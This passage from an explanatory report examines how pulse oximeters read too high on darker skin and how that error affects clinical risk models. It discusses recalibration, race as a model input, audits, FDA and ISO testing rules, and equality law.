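Another option is to train a model to predict SaO2 from the oximeter reading and other data, such as blood tests. In their first study of Covid patients, Fawzy and colleagues used a model that predicts SaO2. Laboratory values could help because anemia and poor circulation affect oximeters, and lactate often rises in shock. But they help only as much as they predict the oximeter's error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points and laboratory values explained 20% of their variance, the remaining standard deviation would be about 4.5 points.

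A learned correction can also make readings more accurate on average while causing staff to miss more of the sickest patients. In the earlier example of an oximeter with a scatter of 3 points, the best estimate is halfway between the reading and the average of 95%, so a reading of 85% becomes 90%. With a cut-off of 90%, staff would miss 5% of patients whose true saturation is 85% if they used the original readings, and half of them if they used the corrected ones. They would have to raise the cut-off to 92.5% to restore the original miss rate. Developers should check how many cases of low oxygen a correction misses, as well as its average error.

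Another problem is that the training data come only from patients who had a blood gas test, so the correction may work less well on other patients. *Technical and regulatory challenges in artificial intelligence-based pulse oximetry* also calls for more diverse data, more readings at low saturations and objective measurements of skin tone.

The correction also depends on the manufacturer's software. *We have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026), an essay by the Interprofessional Critical Care Network, cites Tobin and Jubran's call for manufacturers to disclose their calibration algorithms. Without that information, a hospital may not know whether a software update has changed the error its correction was trained to remove.

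### Recalibrating the model

A developer can also correct the model's predictions and leave the readings unchanged. In an earlier example, a model trained mostly on group A predicted a risk of 15.1% for patients in group B whose true risk was 20%. The developer could find this error by comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes in each group, then add 0.34 to the log-odds for group B, which would raise the prediction to 20%. Changing the alert threshold has the same effect. A hospital that wants an alert at a true risk of 20% can set the threshold at 15.1% for group B.

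This is different from choosing thresholds that give every group the same recall. Coots and colleagues use lung cancer screening to show how equal recall can harm patients. In their example, the benefits of a scan outweigh its costs when a person's risk of lung cancer is above 2%. These are the results of using that threshold for everyone, and the thresholds that would make the model miss about 15% of cases in every group:

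| Group | Cases missed with a 2% threshold | Threshold for missing about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

With the separate thresholds, some Hispanic and Asian people would get scans likely to do them more harm than good. Black people with a risk between 2.0% and 2.3% would miss out on scans likely to help them.

This argument assumes that the estimated risks are correct. If oximeter error makes group B look healthier than it is, a lower threshold for group B can direct care to the patients the hospital meant to treat. It therefore makes sense to correct the risks first and then use one threshold for everyone. Recall might still differ between groups because their illnesses differ or because readings scatter more in one group. Recalibration can't remove either cause.

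Recalibration also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the oximeter, such as death, and enough patients in each group to estimate the correction. The developer would have to recalibrate again whenever the hospital changed its oximeters.

### Race as an input

A model can't apply a separate correction to each group unless it knows which group a patient is in. In the wider dispute over including race, as Coots and colleagues describe it, supporters say that it makes decisions more accurate for every group, while opponents say that it presents race as biologically meaningful and can lead to inappropriate treatment based on race. ICCN's essay rejects any race-based correction of SpO2 and calls for better instruments and confirmatory blood tests instead.

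The objection is especially strong for oximeters because race is a proxy for the patient's skin tone and the device, both of which a hospital could record directly. Race is also often missing from records. In EXAKT, 111 of the 848 patients with linked hospital records had no stated ethnic group. A model that needed race to correct its predictions could not correct them for about one in eight of these patients.

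Leaving race out of a model does not correct the oximeter's error. Skin tone might not capture the whole difference either, since the gap between Black and White patients in EquiOx was twice the gap between patients with dark and light skin. Most hospitals also don't record skin tone, so race may be the only information available for now.

Patwari and colleagues say that algorithms with different settings for different races typically lead to better outcomes for White patients. Correcting for oximeters that read too high in Black patients would usually benefit Black patients instead, by raising their estimated risk and getting them more attention. That makes the correction easier to defend, but a Black patient whose readings are accurate could still get a needless blood test or too much oxygen.

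Measured skin tone and the type of oximeter are better inputs than race where hospitals have them. Race could be a temporary substitute if tests against patient outcomes show that it improves predictions in every group. Developers who leave race out of a model still need it in their test data to check whether the model works worse for one group.

### Showing the uncertainty

Software could also show how uncertain a reading is. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on oximeters includes a sample label explaining that a reading of 90% may mean a true saturation of 87 to 93%, and a reading of 80% may mean 75 to 85%. With a similar margin of 3 points, a reading of 95% could mean 92 to 98%, so the correct oxygen score on Scale 1 of NEWS2 could be 0, 1 or 2 points.

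A trained model could also report a range. Suppose its predicted risk is 12%, and each additional point of SpO2 lowers the log-odds by 0.2. Moving the reading 3 points up or down gives a range of 7 to 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 15%, a blood gas test might change the decision.

A model trained on ordinary readings already accounts for their usual errors, so its best estimate of the patient's risk is still 12%, not the top of the range. The range mainly helps staff decide who needs a blood test.

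A range centered on the reading would still be too optimistic for patients with dark skin if the oximeter reads too high on them. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average and the margin is still 3 points, a reading of 90% would mean a true saturation of about 85.5 to 91.5%, but the label would show 87 to 93%. Wide ranges could also prompt so many blood tests that staff start to ignore the ranges.

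### Auditing for missed cases

A hospital can audit a model by counting, in each skin tone group, how many of the patients who got worse it failed to flag, but finding enough patients is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% recall, an audit needs about 360 patients who got worse in each group. To detect a difference of 2 points, roughly the extra loss for Black patients in the blood gas experiment by Martins and colleagues, it needs nearly 10,000 per group. One hospital can therefore detect only large differences unless it pools data with others.

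ICCN's essay argues that fairness audits focus on the algorithm and overlook the sensor. It recommends that hospitals list every model and protocol that uses SpO2, then ask the vendors for performance figures by skin tone. This would be cheap, and the list would also help hospitals decide which models to recheck when they replace their oximeters.

Where blood gas values exist, a hospital can also compare the alerts generated using SpO2 with those generated using SaO2. This leaves out patients who never had a blood gas test, but weighting can help if the hospital knows how likely each patient was to be tested.

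In the earlier example of selective testing, the records for group B contained 60 cases that the oximeter caught and 4 that it missed, so the oximeter's recall appeared to be 94%. But staff tested only one in ten patients without a low reading, so each missed case in the records represents ten missed cases. Counting those 4 as 40 gives the correct recall of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. The same method gives the correct 80% for group A.

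This works only if the one in ten patients tested are a random sample. In practice, staff test the patients who worry them, so the hospital would have to select some patients at random and ask for their consent, since drawing arterial blood can be painful. Even a small random sample would reveal more about ordinary ward patients than many tests that doctors ordered out of concern.

### How regulators test oximeters

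These corrections would matter less if oximeters were more accurate to begin with. The two most important sets of testing rules come from the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for use around the world. *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) is the new edition of ISO's oximeter standard. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, gives the new edition's publication date as April 10, 2026, and lists the 2017 edition as withdrawn.

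| | FDA, 2013 | FDA draft, 2025 | ISO, 2017 | ISO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | About 10 | 150 or more | 10 or more | More than in 2017 (24 in the 2025 draft) |
| Dark skin | At least 15% | At least 25% in each of three skin tone groups | At least 2 people | More diversity (at least 6 dark-skinned people in the 2025 draft) |
| Highest ARMS (points) | 3 | Below 3 | 4 | Lower than in 2017 |
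| Difference in measurement bias by skin tone | No limit | Below 1.5 or 3.5, depending on saturation | No limit | Manufacturers must measure it |

*Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a Lancet Global Health commission, points out that the 2013 guidance didn't define dark skin. A manufacturer testing about ten volunteers would probably include only two with dark skin, far too few to detect a difference.

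Many oximeters don't meet even the old accuracy limit. Hughes and colleagues found that 12 of their 34 devices failed the 2013 limit, and in the study of 11 fingertip oximeters, 5 had an ARMS above 3. Some of these devices did not perform as their manufacturers claimed.

The FDA's draft would require much better evidence. A tester would match each volunteer's forehead to the ten-shade Monk scale by eye, and an instrument would measure the individual typology angle on the forehead and at the sensor site. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest group would need an angle of −50 degrees or lower, so a manufacturer could not fill the group with people who only look dark to the tester. The manufacturer would collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings and include every volunteer in the analysis, even those with invalid or missing readings.

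The oximeter would pass if it met three criteria with 95% confidence:

1. The overall ARMS is below 3 points.
2. The largest difference in measurement bias between the light, medium and dark groups is below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is 70 to 85%.
3. The difference in measurement bias for a 100-degree change in typology angle is within the same limits.

These limits are fairly generous. An oximeter with a 1-point gap could pass, although a gap of that size can quadruple the number of missed cases.

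The draft also sets no limit on differences in scatter between groups. An oximeter could have no measurement bias but a scatter of 1.5 points in the light and medium groups and 2.8 points in the dark group. If the groups were the same size, its overall ARMS would be 2.0, so it would easily pass. But when true saturation is 91%, it would read above 94% in 2% of light-skinned people and 14% of dark-skinned people. A limit on missed cases in each group would detect this problem.

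The tests would still use healthy volunteers because, the FDA explains, laboratory tests are likely to cover a wider range of saturations than hospital data. That is a good reason to start with volunteers, but regulators would also need tests on patients to know whether an oximeter works equally well in intensive care.

### How the choice of volunteers changes the verdict

Hughes and colleagues applied both the old rules and the ones they expected the FDA and ISO to adopt. Their main analysis used 24 volunteers for each device, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. UCSF lists the final version in the journal Anesthesia & Analgesia, dated April 20, 2026. These are the results from the earlier preprint:

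| Rules | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| Expected ISO rules | 21 |
| Expected FDA rules | 1 |

The researchers also simulated the test with different groups of volunteers. Eighteen of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on who was selected, and more oximeters passed when the groups were larger.

The last row of the table doesn't mean that 33 oximeters are unfair. A small group makes it hard for any device to prove that its gap is below 1.5 points. Suppose an oximeter's average error varies between people of the same skin tone with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The chances of passing the comparison between light and dark skin would be roughly as follows:

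| True gap between light and dark skin | 6 people in each group | 38 people in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 41% | 99% |
| 1 point | 8% | 31% |
| 1.5 points | 2.5% | 2.5% |

An oximeter that performed identically in every group would usually fail a test of 24 volunteers, with about six people per group, but would almost always pass a test of 150, with about 38 per group. These figures depend on how much people vary, but they suggest that the FDA's limits would make little sense without a much larger study than the ISO draft required.

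Only 11 devices read higher on dark skin, but the gap among them was substantial. ICCN reports a median of 1.42 points in the published version. Hospitals may therefore be able to reduce the problem just by choosing among existing oximeters, if they can see test results for each model.

### The dispute over the FDA's draft

Manufacturers objected strongly to the requirement for 150 volunteers. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA called the number arbitrary and urged the FDA to follow the ISO standard. They said commercial laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies, and that this could cause shortages, especially of devices for newborns. AdvaMed also warned that makers of home oximeters might avoid the FDA by selling them as wellness products.

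The concern about shortages is reasonable, but the results from the 34 oximeters weaken the case for small studies. If half the devices can pass or fail depending on which 24 volunteers are chosen, a result from one such group isn't very reliable. In a commentary summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement.

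The American Medical Association asked the FDA for labels that plainly state any known inaccuracy in particular groups, because the agency's draft would require only information on whether the manufacturer had tested the device across skin tones.

The FDA had not finalized the guidance by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began that month, meaning the FDA plans to publish it if it has the resources. Manufacturers had asked the agency to wait for the new ISO standard, which is now out, so the FDA has less reason to delay.

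Even a final version would be a recommendation rather than a legal requirement. It would mainly affect manufacturers seeking permission to sell new or modified oximeters, and hospitals could keep using the ones they have. Martin and colleagues explain that the UK regulator does not approve devices directly, and that manufacturers there do not have to comply with the ISO standard.

### New oximeters in 2026

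Three large manufacturers announced FDA clearances in 2026. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Philips' new reusable finger clip has an ARMS of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. Medtronic says it designed its Nell-EQ processor to give more consistent and reliable readings across skin tones and clinical settings. Masimo (2026) announced the clearance of smartSET on October 17, calling it a breakthrough that could help improve patient outcomes.

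These are manufacturers' claims. In the usual clearance process (510(k)), a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence doesn't establish that the device works equally well on every skin tone or that patients do better with it.

An ARMS of 1.6 would be a clear improvement on many existing oximeters, but an oximeter could achieve it and still be less accurate on dark skin. If half of the volunteers had dark skin and the scatter was 1.2 points, an oximeter that was accurate on average on light skin but read 1.5 points high on dark skin would have an ARMS of 1.6.

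Hospitals need to know each oximeter's measurement bias and scatter for each skin tone group, preferably from independent tests on patients with low oxygen. Better devices will help only if hospitals buy them. Shachar and colleagues argue that the FDA can't solve the problem alone (summarized in Undark, 2025). They recommend combining market incentives and stronger regulation with requirements that health care providers adopt improved oximeters.

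### Whether the law covers errors in a model's inputs

Rules on oximeters don't require anyone to check the prediction models that use their readings. The FDA regulates some of those models as medical devices. In October 2026, Taylor reported that finalizing its guidance on AI-enabled devices was a top priority for the agency, but the guidance was still a draft. Like the oximeter guidance, the final version would not be legally binding.

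In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that covers hospitals and other providers receiving federal health funding. The rule prohibits them from discriminating by race through tools, automated or not, that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

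A model that uses SpO2 but not race doesn't clearly fall under the duty to identify risky tools, because oxygen saturation is not a measure of race. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital may not know about a problem unless it checks the readings. Under the rule as written in 2024, hospitals are therefore more likely to examine a model that uses race to correct an oximeter's error than one that leaves the error uncorrected.

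Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage and the organization can't justify it. A hospital's use of a model with biased readings could meet that description. But the act sets no accuracy standard for medical measurements, and someone would have to show that the readings had caused such a disadvantage. That requires evidence on skin tone, blood gases and missed cases that most hospitals don't yet collect.
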